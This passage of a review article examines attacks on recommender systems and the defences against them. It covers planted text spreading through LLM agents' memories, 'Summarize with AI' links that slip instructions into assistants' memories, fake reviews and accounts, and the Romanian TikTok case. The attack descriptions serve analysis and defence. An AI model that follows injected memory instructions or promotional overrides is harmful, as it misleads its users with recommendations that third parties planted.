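The same group then tested how far planted phrases spread. They added one artificial user to AgentCF, wrote four rare phrases directly into its memory, and removed it after the first of five rounds. By the end, 38% of the 100 ordinary users had picked up at least one phrase in their memories, compared with 2% in a run without the artificial user. In each later round, about 80% of the affected memories still contained one. AgentCF rewrites these memories every round, so the model must have kept reproducing the phrases.

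The effect weakened with distance. Among users who shared an item with the artificial user, 34% ended up with notes that matched the planted claim, compared with 26% of users one step further away and 7% of those beyond that. When the artificial user made the same choices without the claim in its memory, no other user's notes matched it. The experiment shows that ideas can spread through item notes, but the claim was written directly into a memory, which a real attacker could not do.

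The group's own attack, VirusCascade, uses means a merchant would have. A language model infers why people like certain best-sellers and rewrites the target item's description to give similar reasons for liking it. Each fake account then interacts with a few popular items and then the target, in a natural-looking sequence of at most six interactions. The popular items matter because many genuine users have also interacted with them. The main tests used five fake accounts for every 100 genuine users.

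The target's HR@20 averaged 38% across three systems and two types of product, compared with 20% for the best competing attack in each case. Both the rewritten description and the fake accounts' planned clicks contributed. For music in AgentCF, the full attack reached 37%, but only 13% when the clicks were random and 7% when the description was the original. Readers flagged 22% of the rewritten descriptions as manipulated, barely more than the 19% of originals they flagged.

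These results are less alarming given that a random order would produce an HR@20 of 20%. HR@10 averaged 12%, where chance gives 10%. Even without an attack, the recommenders in the music tests did little better than chance, putting a user's actual next purchase in the top 20 about 26% of the time. Exposure before the attack is again not reported. For car parts, fake accounts that clicked at random gave the target an HR@20 of 37% in one system, which suggests that the target already ranked well. With five fake accounts and 500 genuine users, VirusCascade's average HR@20 fell to 12%. The attack probably lifts obscure items, but the tests do not establish by how much, or that a few accounts would be enough on a large platform.

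Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, asked how the number of contacts between agents affects the spread. They ran AgentCF with 100 MovieLens users and gave each user one, two or three films to consider per turn. If a share α of the items carries planted content and a user meets k items in a turn, the chance of meeting at least one of them is:

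1 − (1 − α)^k

In the main experiments α was 0.25, so the chance is 25% for one film, 44% for two and 58% for three. More films per turn generally helped planted content spread, but in some attacks the users' memories followed no steady pattern, perhaps because more contact also brings more honest content, which can lead the model to correct a memory. Contamination typically rose quickly and then levelled off. The researchers derived a formula from epidemic models to predict which configurations would fare worst, but its accuracy varied.

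How far the planted content spread also depended on where it entered. Planted item descriptions reached users directly and then spread back to other items. Planted user memories reached items but had trouble reaching other users through them. Misspellings and similar changes were far less effective than changes of meaning, because the model cleaned up the wording but kept the meaning when it rewrote the notes. This is consistent with the *Virus Cascade* tests, where most small text edits also worked poorly.

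Systems built on newer language models were harder to attack, and those using Claude 4.5 models were the hardest. Results from GPT-4o-mini may therefore overstate the danger to a system that uses a recent model. Hu and colleagues also gave their attacker unusual power. In the main experiments, it controlled a quarter of all users and items and could replace those agents' instructions. The researchers counted an attack as successful if another language model judged a memory to be contaminated, whether or not any recommendation changed.

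### Hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons

Companies have already tried to write to the memories of commercial AI assistants. In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers described a practice they called AI Recommendation Poisoning. In 60 days of reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic, they had found about 50 different prompts designed to plant promotional notes in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 real businesses, including one that sold security products, in 14 industries such as health, finance and law.

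The technique uses links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in, which most major assistants accept. A website can put such a link behind a "Summarize with AI" button. To the summary request, the companies added an instruction to remember them as a trusted or authoritative source, and some also inserted whole passages of marketing copy. If the assistant complies, it stores the instruction as if it were the user's preference and may apply it weeks later when the user asks for a recommendation. Microsoft also warned that an assistant that trusts a site may extend that trust to comments strangers have left there.

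The companies needed little skill. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including a software package called CiteMET and website plugins, which their makers advertise as a way to gain presence in AI memory.

Microsoft protects its assistant, Copilot, by blocking known patterns of prompt injection, separating users' instructions from outside content, and monitoring for new techniques. Users can inspect and delete saved memories or switch memory off. In several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Separating instructions from outside content may help less against the link than against a poisoned web page, because the link puts a company's words into the box where the user normally types.

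Microsoft counted attempts. It did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note, or whether any later recommendation changed, and it said that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Its story of a finance chief who signs a large contract on a poisoned assistant's advice is hypothetical. The report is good evidence that ordinary companies will try this when the tools are free, but it provides little information about how often the attempts work.

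### One piece of text or many accounts?

The cheapest of these attacks need no fake accounts at all, but they reach customers in different ways.

| Attack | What the attacker supplies | Fake accounts | When it can take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake profiles (*IndirectAD*) | Invented interactions | 3 to 15 in the tests at a 0.1% ratio | After retraining |
| Edited listing (*GEO-Bench*) | Up to 60 words | None | At the next ranking |
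| Poisoned histories (*AlignPoison*) | Invented sequences | 0.5% to 1% of histories | After retraining |
| DrunkAgent (Yang, Yu and colleagues) | One description | None | As the agents read and update |
| VirusCascade (Hao and colleagues) | One description and invented interactions | 5 per 100 genuine users | As memories update |
| Planted assistant memory (Microsoft) | A button or link | None | After a user clicks |

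Yang, Yu and colleagues argue that editing a description is more direct and cheaper than paying people to write fake reviews. That is plausible for a merchant who already has a listing, because rewriting the description costs almost nothing and the merchant can replace it if it fails. The merchant also doesn't have to wait for the recommender to be retrained.

Attacks that use text have limits that fake-account attacks do not. If a search step picks ten candidates from a large catalogue, good wording cannot help an item outside those ten unless it also affects the search. Rival sellers can use the same methods, which would cancel part of the advantage. A link that changes an assistant's memory affects one user per click, whereas a few fake profiles can change the item vectors used for everyone's recommendations.

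Some attackers therefore combine text with fake accounts. VirusCascade did much better with both than with either alone. However, its fake accounts made up nearly 5% of the total, almost fifty times the ratio in the *IndirectAD* tests. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) pairs a rewritten title with invented interaction histories. Its program imitates the style of popular titles and checks that the new title stays close to the original meaning.

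A listing also has an owner, so an operator who finds manipulated text in it knows whom to hold responsible. Operators seldom know who is behind a fake account. But the companies in Microsoft's report promoted themselves by name, so being identifiable does not seem to have deterred them.

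## Do laboratory attacks predict what happens on real platforms?

Microsoft could count companies' attempts to plant notes in the memories of AI assistants, but it had little information on how often those attempts worked. Laboratory studies, by contrast, measure an attack's results to a hundredth of a percentage point, but they test systems that nobody is defending.

### What a test on a fixed dataset leaves out

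In a typical offline study, fake accounts take no effort to create and none are removed before training. On a live service, the attacker has to register each account, keep its behaviour plausible over time and get past bot and fraud detection. The *IndirectAD* tests did not include such detection.

Such screening can block many accounts. TikTok (2024) reported that between September and early December 2024 it prevented the creation of more than 400,000 spam accounts in Romania, or about one for every 20 of its roughly 8.1 million users there. It also removed more than 115,000 fake accounts that had got through. These figures don't measure how many it missed.

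The timing of training can also help or hinder an attack. In laboratory tests, the researcher trains the model after adding all the fake clicks, but a platform trains on its own schedule. If its fraud team deletes an account before the next training run, that account's clicks may never reach the model. A system that updates continuously, however, may respond to fake activity before anyone has reviewed it.

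Many studies also assume that the attacker knows a lot. *Spattack* (2025), which presents its own attack, notes that earlier methods often need all or much of the history of which users interacted with which items. Platforms usually keep this data private.

The same poisoning ratio also requires more accounts on a larger platform. A ratio of 0.05% would mean 3 accounts in a research dataset of 6,000 users, 500 on a platform with a million users, and about 4,000 on TikTok in Romania. One person can run three accounts by hand, but running 500 that appear unrelated takes money, software and separate internet connections.

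The percentage of fake accounts may also be the wrong thing to hold constant, because a fake account's influence depends less on the platform's size than on how few genuine users chose the item. But larger platforms usually have larger catalogues, so more items compete for the same 20 places. An attack on a large platform might therefore need fake accounts to make up much less than 0.05% of all accounts, or it might need more than that. Small datasets can't show which is true.

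Finally, people may scroll past an item even when its HR@k is high. A recommender that learns from which items people ignore may then stop recommending it.

### Simulations with a feedback loop

Researchers have to run a recommender over repeated rounds to see what happens after the first recommendation. In *CoSimRec*, Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) built a simulation in which fake accounts act, the recommender updates, simulated users respond to what they see, and their responses feed the next update. The main experiments used 200 users and 1,000 items, 40 of which were targets. Each run lasted 30 rounds, with ten recommendations per user per round. The starting histories came from public data on news reading, film ratings and music listening.

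Their main measure is the share of all recommendation places shown to users other than the fake accounts that the targets occupy. They subtract the share in a matching run without an attack:

exposure gain = target share with the attack − target share without it

The table shows the gain in percentage points when the fake accounts concentrated on the same targets within short periods. "Mixed ranking" combines an item's popularity with its freshness, its quality, its match to the user and the behaviour of other users.

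| Starting data | Random order | Popularity ranking | Mixed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIND (news) | 0.0 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| MovieLens (films) | 0.0 | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| LastFM (music) | 0.0 | 47.0 | 39.4 |

The random order is a useful check because it ignores behaviour, so fake activity cannot influence it. With popularity ranking on the music data, fake activity had a very large effect, a gain of 47 points for the targets. There were at most 60,000 places to fill (200 users, 30 rounds, ten places), so this gain is up to 28,000 extra appearances. The fake accounts made 1,120 interactions with the targets, so each one produced up to about 25 extra appearances on average.

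A large part of this gain comes from the small audience. When the researchers increased the number of users in the music experiment to 1,000 but kept the amount of fake activity the same, the gain fell. They did not test an attacker whose resources grow with the audience.

A second experiment used LightGCN, a recommender that learns vectors by passing information along the links between users and items. The attacker promoted one film at a time, using fake profiles that also contained 20 popular films. Across nine target films, the average exposure gain was essentially zero until fake profiles reached 15% of the number of users. It was at most 0.2 points at 20% and about 3.5 points at 25%. If the lists held ten films, as in the main experiments, 3.5 points would mean that the film appeared on about a third of all lists, because one film could fill at most a tenth of the places. Fake profiles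 without the popular films had almost no effect at any ratio.

*IndirectAD* reported success with 0.1%, far below this threshold of more than 15%. Much of the gap comes from how each study measured success. *IndirectAD* measured the share of readers in a chosen group who saw the target, which was about 1% on Amazon Books. Li and colleagues measured the share of recommendation places the target filled. An item on 1% of ten-place lists fills 0.1% of the places, which they would report as close to zero. *IndirectAD* also optimised its profiles, while the LightGCN attack used a simple template.

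The same paper also reports a conventional test, without the loop, on a smaller film dataset. With 5% fake profiles, the target rose by about 1,250 places but reached nobody's top 20. With 20%, the attack's success rate for the top 20 was 97%. In the simulation with the loop, 20% fake profiles had barely any effect. The two tests used different data and targets, so the loop may not explain the difference, but a high score in one setting clearly need not carry over to another.

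The simulated users are the weakest part of the evidence. Li and colleagues call them "non-bot", but they are programs with assumed probabilities of clicking, liking, commenting and sharing. For news, the researchers also fitted a model to real clicks, but it distinguished clicked articles from ignored ones only slightly better than chance (an AUC of 0.59). Using this model raised the exposure gain from 8.5 points to 10.2, which suggests that the gain does not depend on the assumed click rates. It remains unknown how many real people would respond to the promoted items. The fake accounts could also keep acting in later rounds, so the experiments do not show how long promotion lasts after an attacker stops.

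### One dishonest reviewer

Review sites have a feedback loop even without a personalised recommender, because people tend to try what already has good ratings. In *Hijacking online reviews*, Fujisaki and Yang (2026) simulated 50 items of known quality and a single malicious reviewer who submits two ratings: five stars for the worst item and one star for the best. Honest users then arrive one at a time, choose an item partly by its displayed average, and rate it truthfully with some random error.

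A number called β controls how strongly the average rating influences their choices. Rules of this kind usually make the chance of choosing an item proportional to exp(β × average rating). In that form, one extra star makes an item about 4.5 times as likely to be chosen at the weakest setting, β = 1.5, and about 55 times as likely at the strongest, β = 4.

The attack did the most damage when items started with no reviews. With two honest reviews each, the damage was much smaller, and with five or ten it was close to negligible. Most of this follows from simple averaging. Suppose honest reviewers give the worst item two stars. One fake five-star rating gives it an average of 5 if it has no other reviews, 3 with two honest ones, 2.5 with five and 2.3 with ten.

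Some people deliberately look at low-rated items, and the simulation included them. When they made up a tenth of users, the damage fell noticeably, but increasing their share further helped less. They were better at stopping the bad item from rising than at helping the good one recover, probably because someone has to find an item again once it has dropped out of sight.

Fujisaki and Yang also state that two well-chosen ratings do more harm than rating many items dishonestly, but they do not show those results. Their main finding fits the earlier arithmetic about sparse data, but it offers platforms little reassurance, because sellers who buy reviews rarely buy just one and new products start with no reviews.

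### Paid reviews

Field studies of fake reviews have an advantage over simulations because they involve real buyers and real money. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers in private Facebook groups. The study recorded the products' ratings, review counts and sales ranks before, during and after the recruitment.

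Ratings and review counts rose significantly, but only for a short time. After sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, especially for new products. This suggests that many customers had been misled about quality.

A seller may buy reviews and advertising in the same week, so rising sales alone would not prove that the reviews worked. The researchers therefore used a brief period when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Some sellers lost reviews they had bought, so the researchers could compare similar sellers with and without the benefit of bought reviews. They concluded that manipulated ratings had a large causal effect on sales.

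The study doesn't show how much of that effect came through the recommender. A better rating may persuade shoppers who would have seen the product anyway, or it may raise the product in search results and recommendations, where the extra sales may raise it further. Separating these two effects would require Amazon's records of which products it showed to which shoppers. Amazon emphasises enforcement and reported that it blocked more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023, but that number mostly counts attempts that failed.

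### Fraudulent music streams

Streaming services divide royalties according to plays, so a fraudster can profit from fake listeners even if no real person hears the music. In September 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, with collecting more than $10 million in royalties by using automated accounts to play songs billions of times. Many of the songs were AI-generated.

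The indictment includes Smith's calculation from 2017. He had 1,040 accounts, and each could play about 636 songs a day, or 661,440 plays in total. At half a cent per play, that came to roughly $3,300 a day, or $1.2 million a year. By this estimate, each account earned about $95 a month, far more than an ordinary subscription costs, so the price of accounts, which offline studies leave out, was not an obstacle.

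The case is good evidence that a large network of fake listeners can survive for years, but poor evidence about recommenders. According to prosecutors, Smith spread the plays over thousands of songs so that no single one would attract attention, whereas someone promoting a song would concentrate plays on it. The fake plays may still have changed what the services learned about listeners' tastes, but the charges concern money. Spotify said that only about $60,000 of the $10 million came from its service.

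The Centre national de la musique, a French public body, made a broader estimate in 2023, concluding that at least 1% to 3% of streams in France in 2021 were false. The estimate covers only the fraud that participating services had detected, and Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube did not provide the data it needed.

### The 2024 Romanian election

The recommender matters most in cases of coordinated political accounts, where the evidence is also hardest to interpret. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with almost 23% of the vote, although polls four weeks earlier had put him below 1%. The Constitutional Court annulled the result on 6 December, after Romanian intelligence services published notes alleging manipulation on TikTok.

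Outsiders could see his visibility grow quickly. VIGINUM's *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025), a report by the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, notes that views and followers on his own account tripled in the two weeks before the vote. A hashtag of his name gained 73 million views in seven days. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) traced part of the promotion to a network of channels on Telegram, a messaging service.

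Organisers on Telegram and Discord gave supporters ready-made videos to re-edit so that TikTok would treat them as original. They also asked supporters to comment on popular posts, including those of rival candidates. More than a hundred influencers received payments for videos describing an ideal president without naming one. An influencer with 20,000 followers typically received about €78. Coordinated accounts then filled the comments on these videos with Georgescu's name.

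Romanian intelligence said that nearly 25,000 accounts supporting Georgescu became very active two weeks before the vote. Each reportedly used its own IP address, which made the network hard to spot. TikTok told Romanian authorities that coordinated volunteers produced part of the activity, so some of the accounts may have belonged to real supporters.

VIGINUM infers that the many comments and hashtags made the recommender detect a trend and show videos about Georgescu to people who normally watched other things. This is plausible, because comments are a common engagement signal. But the agency relied mainly on declassified notes, press investigations, and reports by TikTok and outside observers. None of these sources compares people's feeds with and without the coordinated activity, which would settle whether it changed what they were shown. VIGINUM adds that greater visibility does not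 by itself explain why people voted for a candidate.

TikTok denied favouring Georgescu and said after the first round that it had found no recent covert influence operation connected with the election, according to Romania Insider's *TikTok rejects Romania's allegation of preferential treatment given to far-right presidential candidate*. It changed that assessment in later updates.

| Date of update | Accounts TikTok reported | Whom they promoted |
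|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 | 78, run from Romania | Georgescu |
| 17 December 2024 | 4,453, run from Turkey | AUR, a nationalist party, and to a smaller extent Georgescu |
| 7 January 2025 | 22,764 more in the second network | As above |

The second network had 27,217 accounts, about 0.3% of TikTok's users in Romania. That share is several times larger than in the attacks in *IndirectAD*. The accounts had about three followers each and posted comments instead of videos. TikTok concluded that someone had paid a seller of fake engagement to post the comments, but did not know who.

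These may not be the 25,000 accounts that Romanian intelligence described. The totals are similar, but these accounts mainly promoted a party that had its own candidate, and no public document matches the two lists. They had so few followers that they could have reached many people only by commenting on other people's videos or by changing how TikTok ranked those videos. TikTok has not published measurements of either effect.

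*The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a staff report by the Republican majority of the US House Judiciary Committee, argues that TikTok's internal documents weaken the case for annulment. It quotes TikTok telling the European Commission on 7 December that it had found no evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts linked to Georgescu's campaign, but TikTok did not finish reporting the larger network until a month later. The report has stronger evidence about who was responsible. It cites press reports, based on evidence from Romania's tax authority, that another Romanian party had paid for the campaign that officials attributed to Russia.

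The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024. They cover its political advertising rules and, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, the risk of coordinated manipulation of its recommender.

*TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă în ancheta Comisiei Europene* (Dima, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the case was still open and the Commission was still asking TikTok for evidence. Attempts at deception also continued. In the five weeks before the rerun in May 2025, Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* identified 323 TikTok accounts that impersonated candidates or parties.

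### How common and how effective?

Attempts at manipulation are common wherever visibility or plays are worth money or votes. Sellers of fake reviews and fake engagement operate openly enough that researchers can find their customers, and platforms report blocking millions of instances of fake activity. How much gets through is much less certain. Platforms' counts rise both when attackers try harder and when detection improves, and they leave out any activity the platform missed. In Romania, TikTok's count of accounts in networks that had promoted Georgescu rose from 78 to more than 27,000 in a month because TikTok kept investigating.

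The evidence that manipulation has an effect is strongest for paid reviews, where a natural experiment links it to sales. Streaming fraud is clearly profitable, but it doesn't depend on the recommender. For political content, there is good evidence of coordination and of a sudden rise in visibility, but the connection between the two is only an inference.

Laboratory results can't fill that gap. They vary with the ranking method, the data and the measure, from no effect with 15% fake profiles to a visible effect with 0.1%. They do suggest that platforms should expect trouble with new or obscure items, rankings that reward sudden popularity, and small audiences such as a single country or language.

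A better estimate would require data from the same period on what the platform showed each user, which interactions were fake, and what the platform would have shown without them. Li and colleagues could produce the third by rerunning their simulation without the fake accounts. A platform could approximate it by retraining its model with the fake interactions removed, then compare the two sets of recommendations. Outsiders have neither the model nor the logs, and a company that finds a large effect has little reason to publish it.

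## Which defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

The operator of a recommender has logs that outsiders lack, but they don't show which accounts are fake. The operator can try to find and remove fake accounts, train the model so that they have less influence, or build a recommender whose lists provably withstand a limited number of them. Researchers usually test a defence against attacks that existed before it did, whereas a real attacker can study the defence first. In *PORE*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) expect new attacks to keep breaking new defences. Only a proven guarantee holds regardless of what the attacker knows, and the one in *PORE* covers very few fake accounts.

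### Finding fake profiles

Detection starts with features of each account's behaviour, such as how many items it rated, how far its ratings are from each item's average, and how closely it resembles other accounts. In the worked film example, the studio's two fake profiles were identical, and both gave five stars to a film that genuine viewers rated 2.3 on average. A classifier trained on known fake and genuine accounts uses these features to give each account a suspicion score. The operator removes accounts that score above some threshold before training the recommender.

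An attacker who knows which features a detector looks for can avoid them, though this sometimes weakens the attack. For instance, making its telltale pair of items rarer reduced the *IndirectAD* attack's effect by almost half. New attacks may also lack those features. Wang and colleagues attribute the limits of older defences to their dependence on rules of thumb or labelled examples of fraud.

Even if nobody tries to evade it, a detector has trouble when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform has a million accounts and 0.1% of them are fake, the higher of the two ratios in the *IndirectAD* tests. A detector that catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine users would flag 950 fakes and 9,990 genuine users.

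| | Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Genuine | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 | 989,060 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged accounts, about 9%, are fake. The operator would remove more than ten genuine accounts for every fake one. For half of the flagged accounts to be fake, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

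A second check with the same error rates and fully independent errors would leave 903 fakes and 100 genuine users flagged twice, so 90% of those accounts would be fake. But two tests of the same click history will tend to flag the same unusual people, so the second check needs other evidence, such as payment details or how someone opened the account. User reports could also help, although a coordinated group can file false ones.

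### Giving suspicious accounts less weight

An operator can also leave suspicious accounts open and reduce their influence on training, which does less harm to people it wrongly suspects. GraphRfi, a system from 2020, trains a recommender and a fraud detector together. In slightly simplified notation, it minimises:

average over ratings [P(user is genuine) × (predicted rating − actual rating)²] + λ × average over users [−log P(user's correct label)]

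The first part is the usual prediction error, weighted by the detector's estimated probability that the user is genuine. If a prediction is two stars off, the squared error is 4. This adds 3.6 to the sum for a user with a probability of 0.9, but only 0.4 for one with a probability of 0.1, so fitting a suspicious user's ratings reduces the sum only slightly. The second part trains the detector on accounts labelled fake or genuine, and λ sets the balance between the two parts.

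In *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2022) tested GraphRfi against an attacker who knew its data and algorithm. They followed Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Their attack, metaC, calculates how each rating in a fake profile would change the trained model and adjusts the ratings to promote the target. It succeeded even with a few fake accounts.

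The weakness was in the labels, because an operator rarely knows for certain which accounts are genuine. Some fakes therefore start out labelled as genuine. The second part of the objective then trains the detector to classify them that way, and the first part gives their ratings almost full weight.

Lai and colleagues responded with PDR, which treats the labels as provisional and revises them during training. It assumes that the operator can reliably identify some of the fakes beforehand, and they say it works even when only 30% are identified. PDR greatly reduced the effect of metaC. But metaC came out of their analysis of GraphRfi, and PDR repairs the fault they found there, so someone attacking PDR would look for a different fault.

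### Training for the worst case

Adversarial training makes no attempt to identify fake accounts. It assumes that poisoning will shift the learned vectors and trains the model to predict well even after a harmful shift. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, write the standard version as:

new loss = L(Θ) + λ × L(Θ + Δ)

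where Δ = the change of size at most ε that makes L(Θ + Δ) as large as possible

Here Θ stands for all the user and item vectors, and L is the ordinary training loss. At each step, the program finds the most damaging small change to the vectors, then adjusts the original vectors to reduce both the ordinary loss and the loss after that change.

For example, a user with the vector (0.9, 0.1) and an item with (0.8, 0.3) have a score of 0.75. If ε is 0.1 and only the item's vector can move, the worst change lowers the score to 0.66. If the user likes the item, training pushes the score up until even the lowered score is high enough.

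The researchers proved that, in a simplified recommender with a single item, a step of adversarial training leaves a lower error than an ordinary step if ε is small enough, whether or not the data contains fake accounts. Their analysis also suggested that users with longer vectors can tolerate larger changes, so their method, PamaCF, gives each user a different ε. On average, recommendations were 13.84% better than those of the undefended model, and attacks succeeded 44.92% less often than under the best competing defence.

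This is hard to convert into protection against a campaign of a given size, because ε measures how far vectors move, not how many accounts an attacker controls. The objective may also guard against the wrong attacker. The most damaging change to L spoils predictions in general, but a seller who wants to promote one item doesn't need to spoil anything else. *LoRec* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), from the same research group, makes this second criticism and supports it with test results.

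### Asking a language model who looks fake

Like GraphRfi, LoRec reduces the weight of suspicious accounts, but it also uses a language model's general knowledge of fraud. It works with recommenders that predict a user's next item from the order of earlier ones.

1. A language model from Meta's Llama 2 family reads the titles in a user's history and assesses how likely the user is to be a fraudster. LoRec keeps its output as a vector.
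2. A small network combines this with the recommender's own predictions for the user and produces a suspicion score. It learns from simulated fake users, and starts by treating every account already on the platform as genuine.
3. Every so often, LoRec lowers the weight of users whose score is above the average and raises the weight of everyone else.
4. The recommender multiplies each user's training error by that user's weight.

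Step 3 limits the harm from a single mistake. The weight follows an S-shaped curve, and a user moves one unit down the curve each time their score is above average. If a user starts at 2, a value chosen for illustration, three such moves cut the weight from 1 to 0.31, and six cut it to 0.02. A genuine user whom LoRec suspects once can recover later.

The researchers tested LoRec and earlier defences on Amazon video game data, with one fake user for every 100 genuine ones. The attacker promoted five items so unpopular that they appeared in no recommendation list before the attack. The table shows the average HR@50 in per cent. "Adversarial training" is the standard version, which uses the same ε for every user.

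| How the attacker filled the fake profiles | No defence | Adversarial training | GraphRfi | LoRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 0.889 | 0.377 | 0.819 | 0.068 |
| Popular items | 0.904 | 0.756 | 0.895 | 0.105 |
| Optimised (DP) | 0.458 | 0.449 | 0.506 | 0.103 |
| Optimised (Rev) | 0.858 | 0.362 | 0.950 | 0.080 |

LoRec reduced the targets' exposure by 78% to 92%. GraphRfi barely helped, even against the popular-items attack, for which it had training examples. Both optimised attacks worked slightly better against GraphRfi than against no defence. Adversarial training worked against two attacks and had little effect on the other two.

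LoRec had a negligible effect on accuracy for honest users. On news data without an attack, the recommender put the next article a person read in the top ten 11.3% of the time, both with and without LoRec. Adversarial training lowered this to 10.3%. That drop is at odds with the accuracy gains reported for PamaCF, but those came from a different method and a different kind of recommender.

None of these attackers knew about LoRec. Zhang and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that the weight of fake users falls over time, but it assumes that fake users get higher suspicion scores on average. An informed attacker would try to break that assumption. Llama 2 is free to download, so the attacker could generate many histories, keep those that the model rates as unsuspicious, and optimise the attack within that set. LoRec may also share GraphRfi's labelling problem, since it too initially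 labels unknown fakes as genuine. Zhang and colleagues added a training term that discourages extreme scores, which should reduce this problem.

The test campaigns were also ten to twenty times denser than those in *IndirectAD*. Fewer fakes do less damage, but they leave less of a pattern for a detector to find.

### Cleaning a user's history

Later work extended language-model defences to the data a recommender reads when it makes a recommendation. Training is over by then, so giving data a lower weight in training no longer helps. In *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation*, Ning, Fan and Li (2025) consider user histories that contain a few misleading items, perhaps because clickbait tempted the person to open them. Their method, RETURN, edits the history before the language-model recommender reads it.

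Suppose a customer's history contains a skirt, a tie and a pair of heels. RETURN counts how often each pair of items occurs together in other customers' histories and measures how far apart they are. The tie rarely occurs with the other two, so it gets a low score. RETURN picks a random number of the lowest-scoring items, typically three or four in a normal-length history. It deletes any that never occur with the rest of the history and replaces the others with items that fit better. It does this ten times, gets recommendations for each edited history and combines them by vote.

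The tests used CheatAgent, an attack the same group had published in 2024. It uses a language model to choose three items to insert so that a user's recommendations get worse. The table shows, for MovieLens data, how often the recommender's top five included the film a person watched next.

| | History intact | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without RETURN | 21.2% | 6.5% |
| With RETURN | 16.8% | 13.8% |

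RETURN recovered half of the accuracy lost to the attack, but it also lowered accuracy for unattacked users by about a fifth, and by a quarter in one set-up with data from the shopping site Taobao. The paper nevertheless describes performance for unattacked users as almost maintained. On the music data, accuracy was too low for the differences to mean much.

That loss of accuracy matters because an operator does not know whose history contains planted items. Going by the film figures, editing everyone's history improves average accuracy only when more than 37% of histories are under attack. For the Taobao set-up, the threshold is 57%. The operator could edit only suspicious histories, but it would need a detector, which would have the same problem of rare cases and false alarms.

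Deleting the three items that were least likely according to a language model worked almost as well as RETURN on the film data, raising accuracy under attack to 13.0%. This simpler defence worked less well on Taobao. RETURN was also slower, at 0.86 seconds per recommendation compared with about 0.3 for the simplest defences.

The CheatAgent attack was not adapted to the RETURN defence. An attacker who knew how RETURN works could choose misleading items that often occur with what the user already likes, or use fake accounts to make an unrelated item seem related. RETURN still worked when Ning and colleagues added unwanted items to the comparison data in their music test, but a planned attack would need to change only the few item pairs that matter.

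### Checking the text of listings

An attacker can rewrite product descriptions without creating fake accounts, so none of the defences against fake users apply. *GuardAgent*, a paper for a conference in February 2027, uses a language model to detect manipulated titles and descriptions before the recommender reads them.

GuardAgent learns by comparing pairs of listings, one original and one altered to promote the product. It predicts which one was altered and then receives the correct answer. After three mistakes, a second model compares the failed cases to find signs that GuardAgent missed and ordinary advertising language that misled it, then revises a set of rules written in plain English. To judge a new listing, GuardAgent uses these rules and the three most similar examples it has seen.

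The tests of GuardAgent used listings for musical instruments on Amazon and businesses on Yelp. Six known attacks altered the text with misspellings, extra punctuation, synonyms, added praise or complete rewrites, and the tests included only alterations that had improved a listing's ranking. GuardAgent caught 88% of them on Amazon and wrongly flagged 3% of genuine listings. On Yelp it caught 68% and wrongly flagged 1%. A common filter that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability caught at most 2%. Synonyms were the hardest to detect, since replacing one plausible word with another leaves little sign of tampering.

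In the Amazon test, 97% of the listings that GuardAgent flagged were manipulated. That figure depends on the test data, about half of which was manipulated. If only one listing in a thousand were manipulated, the same detection and false-alarm rates would mean that about 3% of flagged listings were manipulated. The researchers recommend human review for decisions with serious consequences, and at that rate a reviewer would read more than thirty honest listings for each manipulated one.

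In a further test, GuardAgent detected every example of DrunkAgent, an attack it was not trained on. However, the example in the paper would be easy to spot because it contains long rows of exclamation marks and an order to ignore previous instructions. No attacker in the tests adapted to GuardAgent. A seller could adapt by submitting a listing, seeing whether the platform rejects it and revising it, much as the *GEO-Bench* attack used ranking feedback to improve its wording. The rules are in plain English, so anyone who obtained a copy could write text that evades them. The tests measured only detection, not how recommendations changed once the flagged text was removed.

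### A guarantee for a limited number of fakes

A certificate is a proved bound on harm that holds for every attacker within a stated threat model. PORE provides one for recommendation lists. Its threat model limits only the number of fake accounts. The attacker can know everything about the system, including all genuine ratings, and each fake account can rate any number of items in any way.

PORE builds many small recommenders in place of one large one.

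1. It draws a random sample of users, such as 200 out of 943, and trains a recommender on their ratings alone.
2. That recommender picks one item for each user in its sample, which counts as a vote.
3. PORE repeats this with new samples, 100,000 times in the main tests.
4. Each user's list consists of the ten items with the most votes.

A fake account can affect only the small models trained on a sample that contains it. PORE assumes the worst case, in which the attacker chooses all of those models' votes, and calculates how many of the user's ten recommended items are certain to stay on the list. The small models can use any recommendation method, because the proof depends only on how the sampling and voting work.

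The certificate's guarantee quickly shrinks to nothing as an attacker adds fake accounts. The table shows the sampling rule applied to a user in the smaller MovieLens dataset, which has 943 genuine users. Each sample contains 200 accounts.

| Fake accounts | Share of the user's models with no fake in the sample | Models with a fake for each one without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 0.3 |
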